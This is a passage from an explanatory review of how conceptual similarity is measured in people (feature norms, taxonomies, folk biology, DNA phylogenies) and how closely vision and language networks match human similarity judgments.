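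The choice of concepts also affects which features seem distinctive. The dandelion was the only flower in McRae's set, so "is a flower" seemed unique to dandelions. Devereux and colleagues added the buttercup, the daisy and other flowers to avoid this.

### From features to distances

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two concepts' feature vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the concepts have the same features in the same proportions, and 0 means they share no features. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a dissimilarity.

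Suppose the norms list four features for each of three animals. The robin has wings, flies, has a beak and is small. The bat has wings, flies, has fur and is nocturnal. The penguin has wings, has a beak, swims and is black and white. If each feature counts as 1 when it is on an animal's list and 0 when it isn't, each animal's vector has length √4 = 2. The robin shares two features with the bat and two with the penguin, so the cosine similarity is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5 for both pairs.

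Devereux and colleagues instead used the number of people who listed each feature. These invented counts break the tie:

| Feature | Robin | Bat | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| has wings | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| flies | 18 | 22 | 0 |
| has a beak | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| is small | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| has fur | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| is nocturnal | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| is black and white | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The cosine is now 796/1,066, or 0.75, for the robin and the bat, and 304/950, or 0.32, for the robin and the penguin. People readily think of flying for both the robin and the bat, but few think of a penguin's wings.

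Many people would also have written "is a bird" for the robin and the penguin. With features coded as 1s and 0s again, adding "is a bird" to both and "is a mammal" to the bat raises the robin–penguin similarity to 0.6 and lowers the robin–bat similarity to 0.4. Devereux and colleagues removed such features before computing similarities, as is common in this field, because these features name a category instead of describing the object. Keeping them puts part of a taxonomy into the norms.

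Two sets of norms can differ considerably even when their makers follow nearly the same procedure. For the 415 concepts that the CSLB and McRae norms share, with the same cutoff of five people, the two sets of pairwise similarities had a Spearman correlation of 0.62, so a network that matched one set perfectly would score only 0.62 against the other. In each of the ten largest categories, concepts were more similar to one another in the CSLB norms. Devereux and colleagues suggest that this comes from their choice of related concepts and their more thorough merging of synonyms. Some of the disagreement must also be due to chance, since many pairs, such as a dandelion and a car, share so few features that a few answers can change their rank.

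### Distances in a taxonomy

In a taxonomy, each category belongs to a broader one. The best-known example for English is WordNet, a database built at Princeton University that groups words by meaning and links the groups with relations such as "is a kind of". WordNet supplied the category labels for ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train many vision networks. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology analysis* (Harispe, Ranwez and colleagues, 2017) surveys the many ways of computing similarity from such structures.

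The simplest way to measure the distance between two concepts in a taxonomy is to count the links on the shortest path between them. For example, a small tree might class robins and penguins as birds, bats as mammals, and both birds and mammals as vertebrates. The robin is then two links from the penguin (up to "bird" and down again) and four from the bat (up to "vertebrate" and down again).

Path length depends on how many levels the tree's makers put in. Suppose they add "thrush", "songbird" and "perching bird" between the robin and "bird", and "seabird" and "aquatic bird" between the penguin and "bird". The robin is now seven links from both the penguin and the bat, and the penguin is six links from the bat. Describing the birds in more detail has put the penguin closer to the bat than to the robin.

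Other measures use the depth of the lowest shared ancestor, which is the most specific category that contains both concepts. In a common formula, which Zhibiao Wu and Martha Palmer proposed in 1994, the similarity of *a* and *b* is

2 × depth(*c*) / [depth(*a*) + depth(*b*)]

where *c* is that ancestor and the top of the tree has a depth of 1. In the small tree, "bird" has a depth of 3 and the species have a depth of 4, so the robin and the penguin get 6/8, or 0.75. The robin and the bat share only "vertebrate", at a depth of 2, and get 4/8, or 0.5. The extra levels lower both numbers but keep them in the same order.

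| Measure | Robin–penguin | Robin–bat | Bat–penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, features listed or not | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Cosine, number of people | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Cosine, with "is a bird" and "is a mammal" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Links in the small tree | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Links in the detailed tree | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Wu–Palmer similarity, small tree | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wu–Palmer similarity, detailed tree | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

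Similarity can also be based on how rarely the shared ancestor occurs in text, instead of its depth in the taxonomy. If one noun in 1,000 in a large body of text refers to some kind of bird, two concepts whose closest shared ancestor is "bird" have a similarity of −ln(1/1,000), or about 6.9. If one in 100 refers to some kind of vertebrate, two concepts whose closest shared ancestor is "vertebrate" have a similarity of about 4.6. Extra levels in the taxonomy no longer affect the score, but the reference now depends partly on what people write about.

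### What lists and trees leave out

People asked to describe a concept rarely list features that are too obvious to mention, such as that a robin breathes and has bones. McRae and colleagues acknowledged that norms favor features that set a concept apart, and they regarded this as a strength because very general features help little in identifying an object. It is more of a problem when the norms are used as a reference geometry. If everyone had listed breathing, bones, a heart and eyes for the robin, the bat and the penguin, the three pairs would have kept their order but become more similar relative to pairs of tools or vehicles.

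Other features are hard to put into words. Most people can recognize an animal from the way it moves but would struggle to describe the movement, except in easy cases such as a frog's jump. If a vision network distinguished animals by gait, a comparison with feature norms would not count this in its favor.

A different limitation of taxonomies is that they divide things up in only one way. A tree that separates birds from mammals has no place for a category of flying animals, which would include some of each, such as robins and bats. In the small tree, the bat is equally far from every bird. The tree also makes all the birds equally good members of their category, although people usually consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin.

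A taxonomy also doesn't cover every connection between two concepts. Harispe and colleagues distinguish semantic similarity from relatedness, which links coffee and sugar even though they are different kinds of thing. A feature list can include some of these connections. For example, the list for celery includes "eaten with dips".

### Do different tasks give the same structure?

If lists, ratings and choices all draw on the same concepts, the references they produce should agree. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, and four raters had checked which features were true of which concepts. In the United States, 18 online workers made 3,600 choices about which of two words was closer in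 meaning to a third, and ten workers rated all 435 pairs for similarity on a seven-point scale.

Suresh and colleagues made a three-dimensional map of the concepts from each task. They compared each pair of maps with a Procrustes analysis, which fits one map onto the other as closely as possible and measures how much of the variation in distances the two share. The shared variation was 96% for features and choices, 84% for features and ratings, and 72% for choices and ratings. The structures agreed well even though the people, languages and tasks differed.

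The researchers then gave the same three tasks to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. The maps from its features and choices shared 72% of their variation, but the map from its ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either of those. Suresh and colleagues concluded that the model may lack a stable conceptual core like the one that seems to guide people across tasks.

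The numbers support the narrower conclusion that most of GPT-3's incoherence comes from its ratings, since its 72% for features and choices equals the lowest of the three human figures. GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a rating scale. The human agreement may also come largely from the coarse division between living and nonliving things. Of the 435 pairs, 225 combine a tool with a reptile or amphibian, and the human maps from choices and ratings showed little structure within either group.

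GPT-3's feature lists also suggest how much listing leaves out. The model produced 580 different features for the 30 concepts, but its initial lists included only 4.5% of the possible concept-feature pairs. When the researchers asked about every pair, such as whether an alligator has wheels, GPT-3 answered yes to 45%. Some of those answers were surely wrong, but a tenfold increase is hard to explain by errors alone. The resulting lists accounted for 89% of the variation in the human feature map, although GPT-3's training data might have included published feature norms.

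GPT-3 is several generations old, and later models have done well on at least one of the tasks. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 openly available models, giving each one 35,000 choices about 128 of the THINGS objects. Models trained to follow instructions matched the human structure significantly better than those without such training, while the number of parameters mattered little. Following instructions may help a model express distinctions it has already learned, which is another reason to doubt that GPT-3's ratings revealed its concepts. Studdiford and colleagues used only this task, so their results don't show whether newer models are consistent across tasks.

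### Folk and scientific classifications

A biological taxonomy seems to be a better guide to the world than a feature list, because biologists have checked it against much evidence. But people classified living things long before there were biologists. Folk biology is the study of how people conceptualize nature, and Medin and Atran's *The Native Mind* approaches it by comparing cultures and age groups.

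Researchers often ask people to sort the names of local species into piles that go together, then average the results into a tree and compare it with the scientific one. In studies with Menominee people, Maya groups and other Americans, the two kinds of tree correlated at about 0.75 on average at the level of groups such as oak or robin. With higher levels included, the correlation fell to about 0.5. The Itzaj Maya of Guatemala, for example, put bats in the same broad group as birds, which fits the wings and flight that bats share with robins but not the scientific tree.

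In 1997, Alejandro López and colleagues compared the Itzaj with students at the University of Michigan, asking each group about the mammals of its own region. People within each group largely agreed with each other, and both groups' taxonomies resembled the scientific one. Although their taxonomies were similar, the two groups reasoned from them differently. The students thought that a disease was more likely to affect all mammals if very different mammals had it. The Itzaj showed no such tendency and often considered how the animals lived and how a disease might spread among them.

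People who know more about living things can agree less with the scientific classification when they judge which ones are similar. In 1989 James Boster and Jeffrey Johnson asked experienced recreational fishermen and people with little knowledge of fish to judge which fish were similar. The novices' judgments were closer to the scientific classification. They had little to go on except shape, whereas the fishermen also considered properties such as how a fish behaves and whether it is good to eat. These are real properties of fish, so the fishermen's judgments could differ from the scientific classification without being mistaken.

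The novices' success also suggests that folk and scientific trees may agree partly because laypeople and biologists noticed the same things. Biologists traditionally classified species by anatomy, which is good evidence of ancestry, but much of it is also visible to anyone. Atran argues that folk and scientific taxonomies have diverged over time but still influence each other. He adds that evolutionary theory might eventually do without the idea of a species, although working biologists may still need it.

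Even a familiar category can conflict with evolutionary descent. Crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with robins than with lizards, yet people usually call crocodiles and lizards reptiles, but not robins. Tools and furniture have no ancestry, so WordNet's categories for them are based only on human judgment.

### A tree computed from DNA

A phylogeny is a tree of descent. When biologists compute one from DNA, nobody has to judge how alike the species look. A simple method starts by lining up the same genes from different species and counting the positions at which they differ. Suppose the robin and the penguin differ at 10% of positions, and the bat differs from each of them at 30%. These counts are too low as a measure of change, because the same position may have mutated more than once. If all mutations are equally likely, a standard correction for a proportion *p* is

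*d* = −¾ ln(1 − 4*p*/3)

which gives about 0.11 for the robin and the penguin and 0.38 for the bat and either bird. An algorithm then looks for a tree whose branch lengths add up to these distances. It joins the robin and the penguin first and connects the bat further down.

Branch lengths now measure genetic change, so naming more intermediate groups doesn't change the distances. *Discovering Novel Biological Traits From Images Using Phylogeny-Guided Neural Networks* (2023) defines the distance between two species as the total length of the branches on the path between them. This is a physical reference, but biologists still have to choose which genes to use and how to model mutation, and different genes can produce conflicting trees. The resulting trees have often differed from older classifications. Science News (2009) reported that biologists were using DNA comparisons to redraw large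 branches of the tree of life.

A network's agreement with a phylogeny is easiest to interpret if the network was given no information about how the species are related. *Hierarchical Conditioning of Diffusion Models Using Tree-of-Life for Studying Species Evolution* (2024) compares several ways of specifying which species an image generator should produce. When each species had its own label, the distances between the learned label vectors did not match the phylogeny. When the generator received scientific names, they matched partially, because related species such as *Lepomis gulosus* and *Lepomis macrochirus* share the first part of their names. Vectors built from the tree matched it closely, which confirms that the method preserves the tree but does not show that the generator learned it independently.

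### Evo 2 and the tree of life

Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in trillions of letters of genetic sequence. Its training data included sequences from bacteria, plants and animals, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026). In 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, compared the model's activations with an evolutionary tree of more than 2,400 species of bacteria.

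*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes Goodfire's method and an independent attempt to replicate it with 2,458 species. For each species, the researchers ran samples covering about 5% of the genome through Evo2 and averaged the activations of one layer into a single vector. They measured distances between species in three ways. The first was cosine distance. For the second, they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbors and measured the shortest path through these links, which allows the species to lie along a curved surface. For the third, they trained a projection to ten dimensions so that distances there would match the phylogeny.

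| Distance compared with the phylogeny | Goodfire's correlation | Repeat attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Shortest route through neighbors | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Trained projection | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The repeat confirms that Evo 2's activations contain some information about descent, but the strength of the match remains in doubt. The two teams' results differ most on cosine distance, the only one of the three measures that involves neither fitting nor a choice of neighbors. The projection scores are also hard to compare, because Goodfire tested its projection on branches of the tree left out of the fitting, while the second team tested its own on the species used for fitting. That should have raised the second team's score, but it was still only 0.50. The second team worked for four and a half days with one graphics processor, and suspects that its species covered the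 tree less evenly than Goodfire's.

Evo 2's training data also included some taxonomic information. In a later stage of training, its developers inserted labels into the bacterial genomes that gave each genome's lineage from domain to species. They didn't train the model to predict these labels, but it could use them to predict the DNA that followed. The comparison would be cleaner with a model trained without them.

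Even without labels, the activations should match the phylogeny to some extent, because both come from DNA. Related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the four DNA letters and similar frequencies of short sequences. A network could represent those frequencies without representing descent, and its distances would still correlate with the phylogeny. Scoring the frequencies alone against the same phylogeny would show how much better Evo 2's activations match it.

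## How the match is scored and how close networks come

The most common score for how well a network matches a human reference is the correlation between their dissimilarity matrices, which was 0.71 for the toy network with the dog, the wolf, the salmon and the truck. Many researchers instead report the squared correlation, called variance explained or R². A correlation of 0.7 is an R² of 0.49, so it matters which of the two a study reports. The other common score is odd-one-out accuracy, the share of people's choices among three items that a network's similarities predict.

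### Odd-one-out accuracy

Researchers infer a network's odd-one-out choices from its activations. They run three pictures through the network, compute the similarity of each pair of activation vectors, and count the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. Random guessing would match one human choice in three. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) computes the score on 10,000 choices drawn at random from the THINGS data and repeats the draw 100 times. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) presents the odd-one-out comparison as a more direct test of human-like concepts than two older tests, which check whether networks make the same mistakes as people and whether their activations predict activity in primate brains.

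Accuracy and correlation can differ a lot. Four items make four triplets, and the toy network has the same closest pair as people do in each one. Its accuracy is therefore 100%, but its correlation is only 0.71. The network's similarities differ from people's on whether a truck is more like a dog or a salmon, but this doesn't lower accuracy because the dog and the salmon are the closest pair for both when all three appear together. Accuracy depends only on the closest pair in each triplet, so it misses many differences in how things that are far apart are rated. With three breeds of dog, however, a tiny error in the similarities can change the closest pair, though it would hardly affect a correlation over a varied set of objects.

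### Noise ceilings

People often disagree about the odd one out in a triplet, so no model can match everyone's answers. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could reach given this disagreement. Researchers estimate it by asking many people about the same triplets. A model does best by giving the most popular answer to each one. If 90% of people agree on one triplet, 60% on another and 45% on a third, the ceiling is the average, 65%.

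Small samples can make the ceiling look too high, because the most popular answer's lead is partly due to chance. If 25 people all guessed at random, the most popular of the three answers would still get about 43% of the choices on average.

For ratings, researchers often divide the raters into two groups at random and correlate the groups' average matrices. If the groups correlate at only 0.8, a network that correlates at 0.75 with one group matches it almost as well as the other group does.

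*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives a ceiling of 67.67% for the THINGS choices, close to Hebart and colleagues' 68%, and reports that the language-model representations it tested score below it. An accuracy of 60% is 88% of the ceiling, so it is better than it sounds. Because random guessing already reaches 49% of the ceiling, it is more informative to measure how much of the distance from chance to the ceiling a model has covered. For an accuracy of 60%, this is (60 − 33.3)/(68 − 33.3), or 77%.

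### Fitting a network's features to people's ratings

*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) was an early large study that compared networks with human similarity ratings. It used six sets of 120 photographs, one each for animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture and vegetables, and one mixed. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within a set from 0 to 10, and each of the 7,140 pairs in a set received ten ratings. The main networks were four image classifiers trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. These networks are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. A network called VGG matched people best on every set. Its last hidden layer describes each photograph with 4,096 numbers, or features.

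For the raw score, Peterson and colleagues took the dot product of two photographs' features as their similarity. They then made a fitted comparison, in which each feature has a weight:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of photographs *i* and *j*, fᵢₖ is the value of feature *k* for photograph *i*, and wₖ is the weight of that feature. If every weight is 1, sᵢⱼ is the ordinary dot product of the two photographs' features. A regression finds the weights that bring the similarities as close as possible to people's ratings.

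The toy network shows how powerful this is. Its four units are the features, and the last two columns use weights of −0.3, −1, −5 and 0.

| Pair | Human rank | Similarity, all weights 1 | Rank | Similarity, fitted weights | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 25 | 1 | −20.6 | 1 |
| wolf–salmon | 2 | 19 | 3 | −22.6 | 2 |
| dog–salmon | 3 | 22 | 2 | −22.8 | 3 |
| dog–truck | 4 | 7 | 6 | −23 | 4 |
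| wolf–truck | 5 | 8 | 5 | −24 | 5 |
| salmon–truck | 6 | 13 | 4 | −61 | 6 |

The rank correlation rises from 0.71 to a perfect 1, but the weights were fit to human ranks made up for this example. The weights also make little sense, because a negative weight means that two things become less alike when both strongly activate the same unit. This is overfitting, where a model has enough adjustable weights to reproduce chance patterns in the data.

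The fit for VGG adjusts 4,096 weights, so overfitting is a real risk. Peterson and colleagues penalized the sum of the squared weights, which discourages extreme values. They also divided the pairs into six parts, fitted the weights on five and tested them on the sixth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. When they scrambled the features before fitting, R² never reached 0.01, so the procedure doesn't find structure where there is none.

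A held-out pair is new to the model, but both of its photographs also occur in many of the pairs used for fitting, so the weights can adapt to the peculiarities of those photographs. Peterson and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with photographs that were not used in the fitting.

| Image set | Human reliability | Raw R² | Fitted R², new photographs | Fitted R², new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
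| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

When tested on new pairs, fitting raises the average R² from 0.37 to 0.68. On new photographs the average is 0.49, so about 60% of the improvement disappears. On new pairs, the scores for furniture and the mixed set are higher than the human reliability, which shouldn't happen if the reliability is a good ceiling and the test is fair. The drop for furniture from 0.67 on new pairs to 0.35 on new photographs suggests that the test on new pairs was too easy.

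The weights also depend heavily on the subject matter. Weights fitted to animals gave an R² of 0.11 on fruits and 0.02 on furniture, which is worse than no fitting. Fitting the weights to all six sets together raised R² from 0.30 to 0.60.

Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted to any five sets could predict the sixth, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.63. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. It would mean that weights fitted to sets such as animals, cars and vegetables predict the similarities among pieces of furniture better (0.62) than weights fitted to other pieces of furniture do (0.35). The R² is also lowest when the set left out is animals, the easiest to predict, as one would expect if the figures measure fit to the five sets that supplied the weights.

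### What a fitted score supports

A high raw score supports the claim that the network has a geometry like people's. A high fitted score supports the weaker claim that reweighting the network's features can produce such a geometry, because the weights come from human ratings and the network itself never uses them.

Peterson and colleagues found that VGG's raw similarities lacked the clear groups and sensible hierarchy that appeared in people's ratings of animals, and that reweighting restored most of both. They then applied the weights to new photographs, divided these into categories by similarity, and had 2,880 people learn the categories by trial and error. Categories based on reweighted VGG features were easier to learn than those based on the raw features. Reweighting older, hand-designed image features made the categories harder to learn, so reweighting can't produce a human-like geometry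 from just any features.

Peterson and colleagues also suggest that the weights may resemble attention. VGG had to tell apart 1,000 very different kinds of things, whereas someone comparing two pieces of fruit can ignore everything that doesn't vary among fruit. This is plausible, given how much context affects people's judgments, and it would also explain why weights fitted to animals work so badly for furniture. But the weights would then be part of a theory of what people do, and the network's similarities are different without them.

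Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, used the same ratings to test how much of VGG's space is needed to predict people's judgments. They compressed the 4,096 features into a few dimensions, each a weighted sum of the features, with weights chosen to predict the ratings. Six dimensions gave an R² of about 0.6 for animals, slightly more than all 4,096 raw features. The most important dimension ran from non-mammals to mammals, and a less important one separated birds from other animals. Much of what distinguishes photographs in VGG's space therefore seems irrelevant to people's ratings, and it lowers the raw score. Jha and colleagues also confirmed that the dimensions learned for one category of images don't carry over well to others.

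### Activations and prompted answers

VGG can't answer questions, so researchers have to compute its similarities from its activations. With a language model, they can also ask which of three things is the odd one out. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, note that behavior is often the only evidence available about commercial models, because their makers don't release the internals. Studdiford and colleagues used the odd-one-out test, which both people and models can take, even though they could have read the activations of their 77 open models. They argue that there is no general way to tell which parts of a model carry its knowledge of concepts, so comparing activations across different families of models may not be fair.

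The two methods can produce quite different geometries. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used both on two open models and compared the results with people's similarity judgments for 48 everyday objects.

| Model | Activations and answers | Activations and people | Answers and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text only) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
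| Qwen2-VL (text and images) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Llama's activations and answers match human judgments almost equally well, even though they correlate with each other at only 0.55. Qwen2-VL's answers match human judgments much better than its activations do. But Du and colleagues took those activations from the part of the model that processes images, whereas the answers depend on the whole model. Activations from a later stage might have matched better, which is the difficulty Studdiford and colleagues wanted to avoid.

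A match in answers is direct evidence of how a model responds to a question but only indirect evidence of the similarities among its internal states. Answers can change with the task, as they did when GPT-3 listed features, made choices and gave ratings. They can also reflect what the model was trained to say. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 advised against stereotypes when asked directly whether women are poor managers, but when assigning words to the names Julia and Ben, it often gave "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "management" and "salary" to Ben.

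### Dimensions behind language models' choices

A single score doesn't show which properties produce the match. To find out, Du and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old, on the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. Gemini received photographs, but ChatGPT accepted only text, so it received the objects' names and definitions. They then fitted SPoSE to each model's choices and kept 66 dimensions for each model because Hebart and colleagues had found 66 for people.

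Most of the dimensions were easy to name: 60 of ChatGPT's, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of people's. Across the objects, 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. All three sets had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport.

The differences mostly concerned appearance. People had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, and the models had no counterparts to these dimensions. The models had more semantic dimensions, which concern what a thing is or what it is for, and some of these were very specific. For example, ChatGPT had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. In one triplet, people seemed to choose by the color red and ChatGPT by whether the objects were protective.

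ChatGPT's lack of color dimensions isn't surprising, since it never received the photographs. Gemini's lack of dimensions for red or black is better evidence of a difference between people and models, because Gemini did receive the photographs and its dimensions included roundness and graininess.

Du and colleagues also tested how well the 66 dimensions predicted each system's own choices on new triplets. These scores show how much a noise ceiling can change a comparison, though they don't measure how closely a system matches people.

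| Whose choices | Accuracy | Noise ceiling | Distance covered from chance to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 91% |

By accuracy alone, the dimensions describe Gemini almost as well as they describe people, and ChatGPT much less well. Relative to the ceilings, they describe the two models about equally well and people considerably better. The models' ceilings are puzzling because Du and colleagues estimated them by repeating 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each with the randomness setting close to zero, which should make a model give nearly the same answer every time.

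### Dimensions behind a vision network's choices

Vision networks have the opposite imbalance. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, a version of the network that did best in Peterson and colleagues' comparison. They used the network's activations for 24,102 photographs of the 1,854 THINGS objects to compute its odd one out in 20 million triplets. They then fitted the same kind of model to the network's choices and to people's, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The resulting similarity matrices correlated at 0.55.

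Two experts classified the dimensions as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear without knowing which came from people. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, such as "food-related", while VGG-16's were mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed. Four other networks also relied more on visual and mixed dimensions than people did, although the visual bias was smaller in one of them, CLIP, which is trained to match images to text.

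Dimensions with the same name could also differ. The best-matched pairs correlated at up to 0.80, but VGG-16's animal dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and mesh.

Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time to find which mattered most for each choice. In the earlier example with dimensions for animals, water and vehicles, the dog and the salmon have a 0.55 chance of being paired when the third object is a canoe. The chance falls to 0.21 without the animal dimension, rises to 0.69 without the water dimension and doesn't change without the vehicle dimension, so the animal dimension matters most. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for VGG-16 than they did for people. In a sizable share of cases, the network and the people made the same choice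 based on different dimensions, and these cases count as complete agreement in odd-one-out accuracy.

These results are compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that models have more semantic dimensions than people. ChatGPT learned from text and judged definitions, whereas VGG-16 learned to label photographs by category. People looking at photographs use both what they see and what they know, so it makes sense that their dimensions fall in between.

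### Dimensions that vision networks share

Some of a network's dimensions may be accidents of its design or training. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for dimensions that recur across 162 vision models. They computed each model's similarities among 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects and broke them down into 50 dimensions per model, or 8,100 in all. To measure how universal a dimension is, they paired it with a dimension in each of the other models, averaged the similarity of the pairs and corrected for chance. A score near 0 means the dimension matches other models no better than chance, and a score near 1 means it reappears in almost every model. The highest score was 0.54.

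For 1,059 of the dimensions, online raters judged what the top photographs had in common. They could recognize no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions were semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual. So although vision networks lean toward visual properties, the dimensions they share are largely semantic.

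The dimensions that models share also predict people's odd-one-out choices better than model-specific ones. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted these choices with an accuracy of 0.42, and the more model-specific half with 0.37. Models with more universal dimensions were also more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.76 between universality and accuracy.

The difference is reliable, but both accuracies are low. The universal half covers about a quarter of the distance from chance to the 67.2% ceiling, and the specific half about a tenth. The specific dimensions contribute as much as the universal ones to a model's own similarities. This helps explain why raw scores are often modest, because a good part of a typical network's geometry has little to do with how people, or even other networks, group things.

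### Scores for recent models

E, Du and colleagues (2026) report the newest large test of odd-one-out accuracy in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open family of models that handle text and images, on human choices together with written reasons based on the SPoSE dimensions. On 453,642 new triplets, the trained models matched between 56.2% and 57.0% of people's choices. They did better than the same models without the extra training, whether those answered at once or reasoned step by step first. Size made almost no difference, although the largest model has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest.

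These scores cover about 70% of the distance from chance to the ceiling. SPoSE, which describes each object with only 66 numbers, reaches 64.1% on human choices, or 91% of the distance. The test triplets were new to the Qwen models, but the objects in them had almost certainly appeared in the training triplets. If the roughly 80,000 training triplets were spread evenly, each of the 1,854 objects would have appeared about 130 times. The test therefore resembles Peterson and colleagues' test on new pairs, and accuracy might be lower with new objects.

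General ability is only a rough guide to how well a model matches people. Among the open models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, the match with people correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, but at only 0.36 with scores on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard but matched people less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, a simple set of word vectors far smaller than any of the language models, did notably well. However, all of these models judged words, while the human reference came from people looking at photographs, so a model could lose points for ignoring an object's color, which it was never shown.

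## How human similarity structure gets into networks

A network may agree with people because both have learned about the same things, and also because its training data may already have contained people's way of grouping them. People chose ImageNet's categories, wrote the captions that CLIP learned from, and wrote most of the text that language models learn from. If the human reference depends on the same categories and language, some agreement is likely regardless of how the world is structured.

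### Class labels

An image classifier learns from photographs, each with a label, such as one of ImageNet's 1,000 WordNet categories. For each photograph, the network computes a probability for every category, and training adjusts its connections to raise the probability of the correct one. This tends to make the network's representations more similar for photographs with the same label and less similar for photographs with different labels.

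The standard procedure does not use the WordNet tree, though. If the network gives a photograph of a robin a probability of 0.6 for "robin", the penalty is −ln(0.6), or about 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 goes to other birds or to trucks. The labels convey the boundaries between categories, but not which categories are alike.

A set of human judgments called Levels helps to separate these two kinds of structure. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people, using ImageNet photographs. Coarse triplets show three different categories, fine triplets show three photographs from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two from one category and one from another. A network's score is the share of triplets on which it agrees with the majority of five people. Muttenthaler,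 Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the preprint of the same work, give scores for individual networks, including two with the same architecture that both learned from ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Used labels in training | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | yes | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
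| DINOv1 | no | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |

ViT-B's scores are what one would expect from training on labels that aren't arranged in a tree. It does very well at category boundaries but barely beats chance (33.3%) on how different categories relate. DINOv1 does just as well at the boundaries without any labels, so labels may not explain ViT-B's success there, though the two training methods also differ in other ways. DINOv1 also learned from photographs that ImageNet's makers collected to illustrate WordNet categories, so human choices still influenced its training.

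A cleaner test changes only the labels. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) took an existing network's vectors for all the ImageNet photographs and found the direction in which the vectors varied most. They split the photographs in half along it, then split them again along the next direction, and so on. Three splits give eight classes. They then trained networks from scratch to predict these classes and compared them with networks of the same design trained on the usual 1,000 categories.

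Networks trained on eight classes matched the THINGS similarities substantially better than those trained on 1,000 categories. The best eight-class network also beat every other model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. An eight-class label carries at most 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for a 1,000-category label, so less detailed labels produced a more human-like geometry. But how the labels divide the images also matters. When Mehta and Bonner made the classes from raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, the networks matched activity in high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network did.

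The eight classes were also subject to human influence. In the main experiments they came from AlexNet, which had learned from ImageNet's labels, or from CLIP, which had learned from captions. The new networks could therefore have inherited human structure indirectly. However, Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends with classes from DINOv3, which learned without labels or captions. They also saw similar trends with broad WordNet categories.

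The test also favors broad categories, because most pairs of THINGS objects combine things as different as a lion and a banjo.

### Captions and other text

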